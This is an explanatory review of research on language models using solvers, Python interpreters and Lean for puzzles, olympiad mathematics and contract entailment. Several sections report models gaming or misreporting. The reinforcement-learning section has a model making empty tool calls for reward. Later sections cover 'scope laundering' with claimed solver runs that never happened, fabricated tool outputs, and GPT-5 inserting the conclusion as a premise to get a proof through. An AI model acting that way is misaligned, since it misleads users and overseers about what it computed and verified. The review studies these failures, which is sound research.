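Other puzzles remain harder for recent models. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, apparently without tools, on Enigmata, a collection of 36 puzzle families. Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5% right overall and 75.6% in the category that includes zebra puzzles, while GPT-5.6 Luna got 70.9% and 63.9%. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved all 50 trivial instances, 33 of 50 normal ones and 4 of 50 hard ones across ten types of puzzle.

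Small changes to zebra puzzles can also make them harder for models. In *MultiZebraLogic* (2025), o3-mini solved only 42% of the 4 × 5 puzzles that contained five irrelevant clues. A model that scores high on ZebraLogic may therefore still need a solver for some puzzles of this kind.

### Editing the constraints one at a time

Szeider's MCP Solver lets an agent write a program line by line, whereas the models in He and Wang's experiments wrote the whole program at once. Its name comes from the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools. The agent has six tools, which let it clear the problem, add, replace or delete an item (such as a variable declaration or a constraint), view the current version, and run the solver. An early version had more tools, but the agent did better with fewer.

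Claude Sonnet 4 solved all twenty test problems, including a zebra puzzle, in all five runs. On the zebra puzzle, the agent added 12.6 items on average according to the detailed results (the accompanying text gives 24.0), replaced none and called the solver once per run. It used about 87,000 tokens, far more than a written solution would normally take.

Problems without a solution took more work. A solvable university timetable needed one solver call and about 107,000 tokens, while an unsolvable one averaged 4.2 calls and about 427,000 tokens. This is probably because the agent has to check that its own constraints aren't wrong before it can conclude that no solution exists.

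A perfect score on twenty problems is encouraging but leaves a lot of uncertainty. A system that fails on 14% of problems would still get twenty in a row right about 5% of the time, and repeating the same problems does little to change that. Szeider also refined the prompts by watching where the agent made mistakes. The experiment shows that an agent can build correct formal problems this way, but not how much the solver contributed, because Szeider did not report how Claude Sonnet 4 would have done without it.

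### Many drafts and a filter

*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses programs that run but misstate the problem. It uses two measures to distinguish these from programs that fail to run. The first is the execution rate, the share of problems for which the method produces at least one valid program, and the second is accuracy on those problems alone. If the method gives no answer when it has no valid program, overall accuracy is the product of the two.

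In their method, the model first drafts a plan in plain language, with some randomness, and then writes a program that follows the plan. If the program fails, the model gets up to two rounds to repair it. The solver then tests every answer option of a multiple-choice question. If no option fits, the program contradicts itself, and if several fit, it is ambiguous. The method discards (prunes) the program in both cases. It repeats this process with up to 20 drafts and takes a majority vote among the remaining programs.

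The main test was AR-LSAT, which contains 230 logic questions from the US law school admission test. The solver was Z3, which developers also use for legal texts. GPT-4o's results were:

| Method | Execution rate | Accuracy among valid programs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 draft, no pruning | 97.4% | 46.9% | 45.7% |
| 1 draft, pruning | 44.6% | 89.4% | 39.9% |
| 20 drafts, pruning | 89.6% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

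Nearly all the programs ran, but more than half of those that ran gave a wrong answer. With a single draft, pruning lowers overall accuracy because it leaves most questions unanswered. But it also identifies many of the bad programs, so other drafts can replace them. Extra drafts help little without pruning. With 20 drafts, GPT-4's accuracy was 45.1% without pruning and 78.4% with it.

A third round of repairs slightly raised the share of programs that ran, but overall accuracy fell from 45.7% to 36.5%. Some of this drop may be chance, since the test has only 230 questions, but the result is consistent with the small effect of retries on He and Wang's zebra puzzles.

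No program survived pruning for about 10% of the questions. If drafts were independent and each had a 44.6% chance of surviving, the chance of all 20 failing would be 0.554²⁰, or less than 1 in 100,000. The model must therefore be repeating the same kind of mistake on some questions, and more drafts won't help much with those. On a further 5.7% of the questions, programs survived but none was right, and on another 5.7% a correct program lost the vote.

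Pruning also depends on knowing that there is exactly one right answer. Multiple-choice questions and zebra puzzles have one, but a timetable may have many valid solutions or none, so a program that finds several is not necessarily wrong. Pruning can also miss a reversed clue like the one about Peter, because the puzzle still has exactly one solution.

The method's twenty drafts used about 125,000 tokens per question, compared with 2,000 for a single written answer. Generating more written answers was not a good alternative for GPT-4o, though, since a vote among 20 of them reached only 38.4%.

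With newer models, the benefit varies. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 83.0% with written reasoning to 93.8% with ten drafts. The 2026 model Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.7% with written reasoning and 95.4% with the method. Ni and colleagues found eight wrong answer labels in AR-LSAT and one question that did not match its text, so even a perfect solver would score only about 96%, which leaves almost no room for improvement over Kimi-K2.5. With GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, the method did clearly better than a vote among the same number of written answers.

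### Training a model to use solvers

The methods so far leave the model unchanged. Sun and Meel instead trained small Qwen3.5 models to translate problems for a solver. The models first learned from 1,260 problems with correct solver programs and then practised on 1,575 puzzles by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives a numerical reward for each.

The puzzles come from SAT-Bench, a set of generated logical formulas that a language model has turned into stories. The task is always to decide whether all the conditions in a story can be true together. A correct yes or no earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses slightly more than 1 point, so random guessing loses points on average. The model solving the puzzle also gets 0.1 points for a readable answer and 0.1 for a program that runs with the required solver.

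The reward also covers the translation step. Each story comes from a known formula, so Z3 can check whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to the original. If it is, the model earns another point. In one example, the model left out one of four conditions and still earned this point, because the other three implied the missing one.

Qwen3.5-9B scored 14.1% on SAT-Bench before training, largely because fewer than 20% of its answers were in a readable format. It reached 70.0% after training on the worked solutions and 97.2% after reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna 92.0%. A fairer comparison is Qwen3.5-9B after reinforcement learning with code execution but without special rewards for using solvers, which scored 83.5%.

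When Sun and Meel removed the reward for equivalence, the model began to make empty tool calls. It imported Z3 and printed a message, which was enough to earn the 0.1 points for a working program. Accuracy fell only to 91.2%, but the share of equivalent formulas fell from 94.0% to 80.6%. At least a tenth of the answers must therefore have been correct by chance, which happens easily on yes-or-no questions.

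The training partly carried over to other puzzles. On Enigmata, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 33.9% to 59.9% with the solver rewards and to 47.9% without them, but stayed behind Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In the category with the zebra puzzles, the two trained versions scored about the same, 82.8% with the solver rewards and 83.3% without them, and both were ahead of the larger models.

On one star-placement puzzle from Enigmata, the trained model's first program accidentally banned stars from every cell of the grid, so the solver found no solution. The puzzle was supposed to have exactly one solution, so the model attributed the failure to its own constraints and wrote a second program, which solved the puzzle. However, the reward for equivalent formulas requires a correct formula to compare against. Sun and Meel had one for every training puzzle, but users who describe a scheduling problem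 in their own words usually don't have one.

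## Competition mathematics with a Python interpreter

A solver can rule out all but one arrangement of a zebra puzzle because the number of arrangements is finite. Many competition problems ask about all positive integers or all triangles, and no program can try them all. A Python program may find the right answer by testing many cases, but the solution also needs an argument for the untested cases.

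### Finding an answer without proving it

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, discuss a problem about six consecutive positive integers. The task is to find all such sets that form three pairs in which the product of one pair plus the product of another equals the product of the third. A short program can search for them:

```python
from itertools import permutations

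for n in range(1, 1001):
    if any(a*b + c*d == e*f
           for a, b, c, d, e, f in permutations(range(n, n + 6))):
        print(n)
```

It prints 1, 2 and 6, the smallest numbers of the sets {1, …, 6}, {2, …, 7} and {6, …, 11}. In the last set, for example, 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. These three sets are the correct answer, but the program tested only the first thousand values of n, and a pattern can break later. The formula n² + n + 41, for instance, gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 41².

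A few lines of algebra close the gap. The two products on the left use four different numbers from the set, so their sum is at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) = 2n² + 6n + 2. The product on the right is at most (n + 4)(n + 5) = n² + 9n + 20. The two sides can be equal only if

2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20, or (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0,

which means that n is at most 6. The program now has to test only six values, and its search becomes part of a complete proof.

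Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right answer without this step. Its algebra covered only the case where the two largest numbers form the pair on the right, which yields the set starting at 6. It then ran a script that found the other two sets, which completed the answer. The argument was still incomplete, and the model concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this behaviour tool-induced myopia, meaning that a model with a tool available narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. The term doesn't cover solutions that contain the necessary derivation and use code only for exact calculation. In an example from *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* by Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), a model derived the expression 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ and then used Python to compute its maximum, √(324² + 432²) = 540. The argument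 is complete, and a pocket calculator could have done the calculation.

The missing step can also be hard to spot. In another problem, a chess king starts in the top left corner of a 7 × 7 board and may never move within a column. The task is to find the largest number of cells it can visit without repeating one. o4-mini correctly answered 43, but justified the upper limit with a "sharper" counting argument that it never gave. A short argument proves the limit. Every move takes the king from an odd column to an even one or back. The even columns have 21 cells, so a path that starts in column 1 can include at most 22 cells in odd columns, for a total of 43.

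### The PYMATH experiment

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compiled PYMATH, a dataset of 1,679 problems for which Python helps but isn't enough. About 86% come from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and the rest from three other sources. GPT-5 selected the problems. Two of the researchers checked a sample, and both agreed with 76.2% of its selections, so perhaps a quarter of the dataset doesn't quite fit the description.

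The researchers used 1,000 problems for evaluation and kept the rest for training. Seven models attempted the problems with and without their providers' code interpreters. When a model had an interpreter, it chose when to run code.

The first of the study's four measures is accuracy, the share of final answers that are correct. The other three assess the argument, and only in solutions with a correct final answer. For the miss rate, GPT-5 splits a reference solution into steps and counts how many are missing from the model's solution. For the win rate, GPT-5 compares two solutions by the same model, one with Python and one without. It scores both for errors of logic, assumption, strategy and arithmetic, and picks the one with the lower average score. The fourth measure comes from a process reward model, a small model trained on about 800,000 labelled steps to judge whether each step of a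 solution is correct.

In the table, an arrow leads from the result without Python to the result with it:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Miss rate (%) | Comparisons won with Python (%) | Step score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 41.4 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 45.6 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 50.9 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
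| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 44.0 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 47.3 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 45.4 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 58.6 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 47.6 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

Accuracy rose by 19.3 percentage points for o4-mini and 12.5 for Claude Opus 4, and these two models account for more than four fifths of the average gain. The other five gained 1.3 points on average. One of them, GPT-4.1-mini, lost 1.3 points, which could easily be chance.

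The arguments mostly got somewhat worse with Python. All seven models left out more steps, but the average increase was 2.6 percentage points, only about a quarter of a step in a ten-step solution. When GPT-5 rated each type of error separately, arithmetic errors became rarer, while errors of logic, assumption and strategy became more common in nearly all the models.

The two models that gained most in accuracy are also the exceptions in the pairwise comparison. o4-mini's result is practically a tie, but Claude Opus 4 clearly did better with Python, even though it ran code on 99.8% of the problems. Frequent use of Python therefore doesn't have to weaken the argument, at least in GPT-5's judgement. But Claude's step score from the process reward model was 20 points lower with Python, so at least one of the two measures must be misleading here.

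For most models, the gap in argument quality grew with the number of tool calls. When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues grouped the problems by number of calls (0–3, 4–7, 8–11, and 12 or more), the solutions without Python generally won more of the comparisons in the groups with more calls. This doesn't show that the calls weakened the arguments, because harder problems probably need more calls and are also harder to prove. The length and complexity of the code had no clear relation to the number of missing steps.

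The researchers also read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model themselves, all with correct answers but poor results on the other three measures. They found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. Because they picked the worst cases, this figure is a poor estimate of how common the problem is overall. The automatic measures raised a false alarm in nearly half of these cases.

### How strong the evidence is

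GPT-5 selected the problems, compared the solutions, counted the missing steps and was also one of the seven models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the mathematics evaluation platform MathArena, warns that language models are biased judges of proofs and tend to favour their own work. A preference for its own work should matter less here, because each comparison is between two solutions by the same model. GPT-5's instructions are a bigger concern, because they count unjustified leaps as errors and favour clearer reasoning in a tie. A solution that relies on a computer search may therefore lose even if the search covers every case.

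Some of the differences are also small enough that they could be due to chance. If a comparison required both solutions to be correct, GPT-4.1's win rate of 45.6% is based on at most 246 problems. In 246 fair coin flips, the share of heads would be at least that far from 50% about one time in six. The results for GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini are less likely to be due to chance.

The process reward model is weak on long solutions. It gave GPT-4.1-mini a score of 93.0% and GPT-5 only 57.5%, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge this and use the scores mainly to compare each model with itself.

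The miss rate treats every departure from the reference solution as a gap, including valid alternative routes. Even without Python, the models left out 46.2% of the reference steps in solutions with correct answers, and many of these solutions probably took another valid route. The problems that a model can solve only with Python are probably harder than the others. If the miss rate for each version covers all of its correct answers, part of the increase may come from these harder problems.

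Whether a missing step matters depends on what the user needs. A student who has to hand in a proof can't use a list of tested cases, while someone who needs only the number will usually prefer the more accurate version. But even for someone who needs only the number, a missing step makes a wrong answer harder to notice.

### Attempts to improve the arguments

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was an extra sentence in the prompt telling the model to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The second was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to produce the preferred one. The preferred answers were solutions that GPT-4.1 had written with the extra sentence in its prompt. To create the rejected answers, GPT-4.1 rewrote passages of those solutions to rely more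 heavily on the code output, without changing the results.

| GPT-4.1 with Python | Accuracy | Miss rate | Wins against the original | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.0% | 49.9% | – | 85.9% |
| Extra sentence | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| Preference training | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3% |

The extra sentence barely changed the arguments and removed most of the accuracy gain that GPT-4.1 had got from Python. Training worked better, but it raised accuracy by only six problems out of 1,000. It also taught the model to avoid the habits that GPT-5 penalises as a judge, so the higher win rate may partly reflect a change of style. Step scores fell with both remedies.

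### Geometry and programs that fail

Bai and colleagues found that the benefit of Python depends on the type of problem. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to run code while solving problems. Running code led to large gains in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but very little in geometry, even after training. In geometry, the difficult part is often translating the description of a figure into the right construction or equations, which the model has to do itself.

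Bai and colleagues also looked at programs that failed to run. The trained model gave 960 answers to 60 problems from the American competition AIME, and 345 were correct. Of the correct answers, 39.4% contained at least one program that had failed. They suggest that a failure can help, because the error message prompts the model to revise its work.

Their numbers support this only in part. A calculation from them shows that 49% of the answers were correct when every program ran, compared with 26% when at least one failed. A failed program is therefore still a sign that the answer may be wrong, although difficult problems may cause both. In about 5% of the correct answers, an earlier program failed and the last one ran, so revision probably helped. In another 34.5%, the last program failed, so the model must have found the answer in its written reasoning or in earlier output.

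A program that runs can be more misleading than one that fails with an error. In 36.0% of the wrong answers, all the code ran without an error message. Bai and colleagues think models tend to accept such results without checking them further.

### What distinguishes effective use

*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models on mathematical, logical and planning tasks. Qwen3-8B got 66.5% right, Qwen2.5-7B 36.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 10.3%. Qwen3-8B checked intermediate results and worked backwards from the goal in at least 96% of its answers. It abandoned a failed approach and tried another in 44%, compared with 9% and 7% for the other two. All three models regularly divided problems into smaller parts.

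Three models are too few to show that these habits cause better results, so the researchers also trained models on worked solutions that contained them. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 49.5% on three sets of competition problems when trained on these solutions and 44.7% when trained on ordinary ones. A coding version of the same model improved from 51.6% to 52.8%. But Qwen3-8B fell from 74.0% to 65.6%, possibly because the new solutions displaced useful habits it already had. Its answers contained fewer words such as "wait" and "check" after this training.

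Models can also rely on Python too little. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) describes models that complete a derivation in words and run code only to confirm it. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found models that did long calculations by hand before running code, or recalculated Python's results instead of relying on them. To correct this, the researchers inserted hints at suitable points in 30 solutions and began training a 32-billion-parameter model on them. Its average accuracy on five tests rose from 77.5% to 81.3%. A version trained on 800 solutions with only a general hint to use Python reached 81.8%, so the main advantage of the carefully placed hints was lower token use.

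### Results for newer models

The models in the PYMATH experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at writing proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. Tool-induced myopia may therefore be less of a problem now, though a model that can write a proof may still skip it when a search is easier. *Beyond Benchmarks* also found that models often claim to prove false statements taken from research mathematics. A proof checker would reject these proofs, but the model would first have to write them in a formal language.

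Python doesn't always raise accuracy for newer models either. In *TIDE-Bench*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 500 problems from Omni-MATH. With tools, GPT-5 improved slightly, from 63.8% to 64.6%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 68.4% to 60.0%. They conclude that running code helps only if the model first states the problem correctly. How researchers connect the tool may also matter, because GPT-5 gained 4.4 points on PYMATH, which takes most of its problems from Omni-MATH. Training seems to matter too. Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points in *TIDE-Bench*, while Lin and Xu measured a 15-point gain on a similar set of problems after training it to use Python.

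The gains are much larger when the task is to find an object that meets certain conditions. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 329 generated problems of this kind, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The model had to give a valid solution or state that none exists. When given tools, it could run Python with general-purpose solvers for up to eight rounds.

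| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.5% | 36.5% |

In these problems, a search can replace a proof. Anyone can check a placement of queens against the rules, so it doesn't matter how the model found it. Showing that no solution exists requires an exhaustive search, but the test checks only whether the model's answer of "no solution" is correct.

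Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably gained the most because it ran without extended reasoning, and the solver substituted for it. Many models needed several attempts to write a working program. When Pati and colleagues cut the recorded runs off after four rounds instead of eight, accuracy fell by up to 37 points. However, the models weren't told about either limit and might have used four rounds more efficiently if they had been.

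## Translating contracts into logic and reporting the solver's verdict

In a queens puzzle, "no solution" means that no placement works. The same result can prove that a contract guarantees a certain protection. The solver looks for a situation in which everyone keeps to the contract but the protection is still missing, and "no solution" means that no such situation exists.

### Entailment as a search for a counterexample

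In logic, a premise P entails a hypothesis H if H is true in every situation in which P is true. This is the case exactly when "P and not H" is unsatisfiable, which means that no situation makes the whole statement true. P contradicts H if "P and H" is unsatisfiable. If both statements are satisfiable, P leaves the question open and H is neutral. A program can therefore find the label by running a solver twice:

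| "P and not H" | "P and H" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | entailed |
| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | contradicted |
| satisfiable | satisfiable | neutral |
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | P contradicts itself |

The last row matters because a premise that contradicts itself is never true, so it entails every hypothesis. If a model mistranslates a clause into a contradiction and the program runs only the first test, the result will always be "entailed".

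Z3, the solver Ni and colleagues used for law school questions, can run these tests on formulas in first-order logic. First-order logic is a formal language for statements about all or some objects of a kind.

### A clause with a missing assumption

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a non-disclosure agreement, a contract in which a recipient promises to keep another party's information confidential. The premise is that the recipient shall use the information solely for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The hypothesis is that the recipient shall not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. On a quick reading, the two seem to mean the same thing.

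One way to translate contract terms into logic uses three properties of a purpose p. Allowed(p) means that the recipient may use the information for p, Disclosed(p) means that the other party disclosed it for p, and Stated(p) means that the agreement names p.

- P: for every p, if Allowed(p), then Disclosed(p).
- H: for every p, if Allowed(p), then Stated(p).

"P and not H" is satisfiable if some purpose is allowed but not stated. P also requires that the other party disclosed the information for this purpose, and nothing rules that out. For instance, the agreement might name only the evaluation of a joint venture, while the company later hands over its accounts for a tax audit. "P and H" is also satisfiable, for example if the joint venture is the only allowed purpose. The hypothesis is therefore neutral.

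The result changes if the translation includes a further assumption:

- A: for every p, if Disclosed(p), then Stated(p).

An allowed purpose must be disclosed, and a disclosed purpose must be stated. A counterexample would be an allowed purpose that is not stated, which is now impossible. "P and A and not H" therefore has no solution, so the hypothesis is entailed.

Whether A is justified depends on the rest of the agreement and on what a lawyer would assume. Unlike a zebra puzzle, a contract rarely states everything the solver needs.

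### Five models on non-disclosure agreements

Wang and colleagues started from ContractNLI, a dataset based on 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Its original labels reflect how a person would interpret the contract. The researchers relabelled 400 examples according to the strict logical test and changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral. For some of the newly neutral examples, they also wrote a slightly different hypothesis that the clause does entail or contradict, which brought the dataset to 610 examples.

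Five models labelled the examples in four ways. In the first, the model read the annotation guidelines and answered directly. In the second, it answered directly using the longer prompt written for formal reasoning. In the third, it translated the texts into formulas and judged the formulas itself. In the fourth, Z3 judged the formulas instead.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, longer prompt | Model judges formulas | Z3 judges formulas |
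|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

When the models judged their own formulas, Claude's accuracy rose by about 20 points, Qwen's and Llama's rose by a few, and DeepSeek's and gpt-oss's fell. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that formal structure improves accuracy therefore holds mostly for Claude. With Z3, only Claude did better than when it answered directly, and DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama scored at most marginally above the 48% that always answering "neutral" would score.

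The types of error differ more clearly. When Claude answered directly, it wrongly called a neutral hypothesis entailed in 20.3% of all examples and contradicted in 10.5%, apparently because it added assumptions that the clause doesn't contain. With Z3, these shares were 3.9% and 0.7%. For the other four models, the most common error with Z3 was a "neutral" verdict when the clause entailed the hypothesis, which occurred in 14.9% to 27.3% of all examples.

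A false "entailed" may lead a lawyer to rely on a protection that the contract doesn't provide, while a false "neutral" usually just means they have to check the clause again.

### Why the sound solver scored lower

Z3 is sound, so its mistakes in this test come from the formulas it receives. As with the question about light-years, Z3 can't supply an assumption that the translation leaves out, so it has to return "neutral". The model judged the same formulas but had also processed the original text, so it may still correctly answer "entailed", even though its own formulas don't justify that answer.

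Models also often failed to write working code for Z3. Even with three rounds to repair a faulty program, 6.1% of the programs from gpt-oss, 15.6% from Qwen, 23.6% from DeepSeek and 28.7% from Llama remained unusable. For the first three models, the published figures roughly add up only if unusable programs count as wrong answers. Excluding those programs raises Z3's accuracy to about 64% for gpt-oss, 57% for Qwen and 59% for DeepSeek, which closes most of the gap for gpt-oss and DeepSeek and nearly half of it for Qwen.

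The paper is inconsistent about Claude's errors. The main text reports errors in Claude's code in roughly 25.5% of cases. But this figure is 100% minus the 74.5% accuracy, and the appendix defines it as the share of wrong classifications. The appendix also reports that none of Claude's programs remained unusable after the repairs. The 25.5% therefore counts wrong labels, including those from programs that ran without any problem.

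The types of error listed for Claude with Z3 add up to only 12.0% of the examples, fewer than its reported score implies. If the list were complete, Claude with Z3 would have scored 88%, more than the 83.0% it achieved by judging the formulas itself. The evidence that the solver scored lower is therefore stronger for the other four models than for Claude, although much of their difference comes from unusable programs.

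### How far the annotators agreed

Two annotators gave the same label in 81.0% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.627. This implies that the annotators would agree in about 49% of cases by chance. A logician decided the cases where they disagreed.

If the logician sided with each annotator about half the time, each annotator matched the final label in roughly 81 + 9.5 = 90.5% of cases. That is a fairer human benchmark than 81%, which is also not the highest score a model could reach. Claude's 83.0% therefore does not show that it performs better than humans.

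However, the disagreements complicate the comparison between the model and Z3, because most were between "entailed" and "neutral", which is also where the two methods tend to differ. In one example, the premise covers all disclosed information regardless of its form, and the hypothesis is that confidential information may include information conveyed verbally. The label is "neutral" because treating speech as a form of disclosure counts as an extra assumption, though many lawyers would probably accept it without hesitation.

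Under the guidelines, annotators also had to label ambiguous cases as neutral and flag them for review, which favours a cautious method. Under a more ordinary legal reading, Z3 would probably do worse unless the models also translated the usual background assumptions.

Wang and colleagues suggest leaving this decision to lawyers. When Z3 returns "neutral", it could search for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the result. In the example about purposes, a lawyer would then only have to decide whether the agreement lists every purpose for which a party discloses information. The researchers haven't tested this proposal.

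### Claimed solver runs that never happened

When the models judged their own formulas, the prompt told them to run the solver to get the label. They often answered "entailed" or "contradicted" as if they had run it, although Z3 returned "neutral" for the same formulas. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. Its rate ranged from 15.3% for gpt-oss to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding invalid programs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%.

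These rates measure how often the model's label differed from Z3's in this particular way, so they leave out cases where a model never ran the solver but happened to give the same label. The researchers also don't describe any tool that would have let the models run Z3 in this condition, so the prompt may have asked for something the models couldn't do. If so, the models should have said that, but the results don't show how often they would skip an available solver.

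*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) provides more direct evidence on tool use in general. It gave 13 mostly older models simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools and compared their answers with records of what had been run. Agents reported a result without having received any tool output in anywhere from 0% of runs (GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B) to 42.5% (Hermes 3, based on Llama 3.1 8B). The true rates are probably higher, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged as invented.

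The host program caused much of the problem. Many models wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same response, and the host program accepted the answer and ended the run before executing the call. Among the commercial models, this explains 462 of the 469 runs without a tool call. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this host program and in 93.5% with a standard function-calling interface. Developers can therefore prevent many of these cases by pausing the model after each tool call until the host program returns the real output.

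Users can't easily spot an invented result. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes chats in which an assistant presented made-up output as the result of running code. Some users noticed this, but others didn't comment on it.

A tool that runs but returns nothing useful can lead to similar answers. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, made models call tools that always returned unusable data. When the output had the status "error", no responses were dishonest. When the status was "ok" but the value was empty, corrupted or otherwise unusable, up to 45.3% of responses stated a value the output didn't support or gave an invented reason for declining.

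Newer models seem to do better. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of tests by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing results in 26.0% of requests that required a tool it didn't have, compared with 84.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 also describes that model as less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim it has completed a task. Even so, a record of the solver run is better evidence than the model's statement that it ran the solver.

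### Valid proofs from wrong translations

A record of the run doesn't show whether a solver or proof checker worked on the right formula. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models would change a problem's premises to make a proof possible, which they call formalization gaming. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated 303 logic problems from English into Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, and tried to prove or refute each conclusion.

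When the models translated and proved in one pass, Lean accepted 87–99% of their code, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. Models that couldn't find a proof usually reported the failure. In the standard version, where the models chose the answer themselves, 94–98% of their definite answers were correct.

The researchers also asked the models to prove each conclusion true in one run and false in another. If the premises are consistent and the translation is faithful, at most one attempt can succeed. Both attempts succeeded on 7 to 11 of the 203 problems from FOLIO, one of the two datasets, depending on the model and prompt. Most of these problems had premises that already contradicted each other in English. After Kim and colleagues removed the faulty problems, at most four such double successes remained.

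Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified 124 wrong answers from the one-pass experiments and judged the translation faithful in 95 of them. If those judgments are right, many of these problems must be ambiguous or have wrong labels, because a valid proof from faithfully translated premises can't establish something that doesn't follow from them.

The results were worse when the researchers split the work into two stages. The model first translated the problem, then was given its translation and told to prove the conclusion without changing the premises. GPT-5's accuracy on FOLIO fell from 85.3% to 69.9%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 86.6% to 76.4%. One possible reason is that the models couldn't correct translation mistakes found during the proof.

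Despite the instructions, GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues analysed 105 of these cases, and in 59 the added premise was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the premises in the second stage, but it sometimes mistranslated them in the first.

One problem shows both kinds of failure. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. Connecting the two requires a rule that links success at a place to success at the event held there. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully but omitted the rule. When it couldn't prove the conclusion, it added the conclusion as a premise, but its final answer was still "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated "in Tokyo" as "in the last Olympics", which made the premise and conclusion identical. Lean accepted the trivial proof,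 and the answer "true" matched the label.

A program can detect GPT-5's change by comparing the premises before and after the proof. This comparison can't detect DeepSeek-R1's mistake, because the premises stayed the same, and the model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed it too. Their finding that gaming is rare therefore applies only to the kinds of gaming they could detect.

### Checking a translation by translating it back

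One way to look for such mistakes is to translate the formula back into English and then into logic again. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to do this for 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Z3 then searched for a situation where one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the two formulas are equivalent.

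Depending on the model and the area of law, the formulas were equivalent for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules. In the most effective version of the method, Claude identified which translation step had failed, and the system redid that step and any later ones. This raised the share to between 85.3% and 94.7%.

Equivalent formulas can still both be wrong. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version produced from it and the second formula will lack that condition too. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore used a small language model to compare each original rule with its English back-translation. It found a contradiction or no clear relation for 16.2% of the rules that had passed the equivalence test and 28.7% of those that had failed. The small model is unreliable on legal text, so these numbers are rough, but they suggest that passing the test is only moderate evidence of a faithful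 translation.

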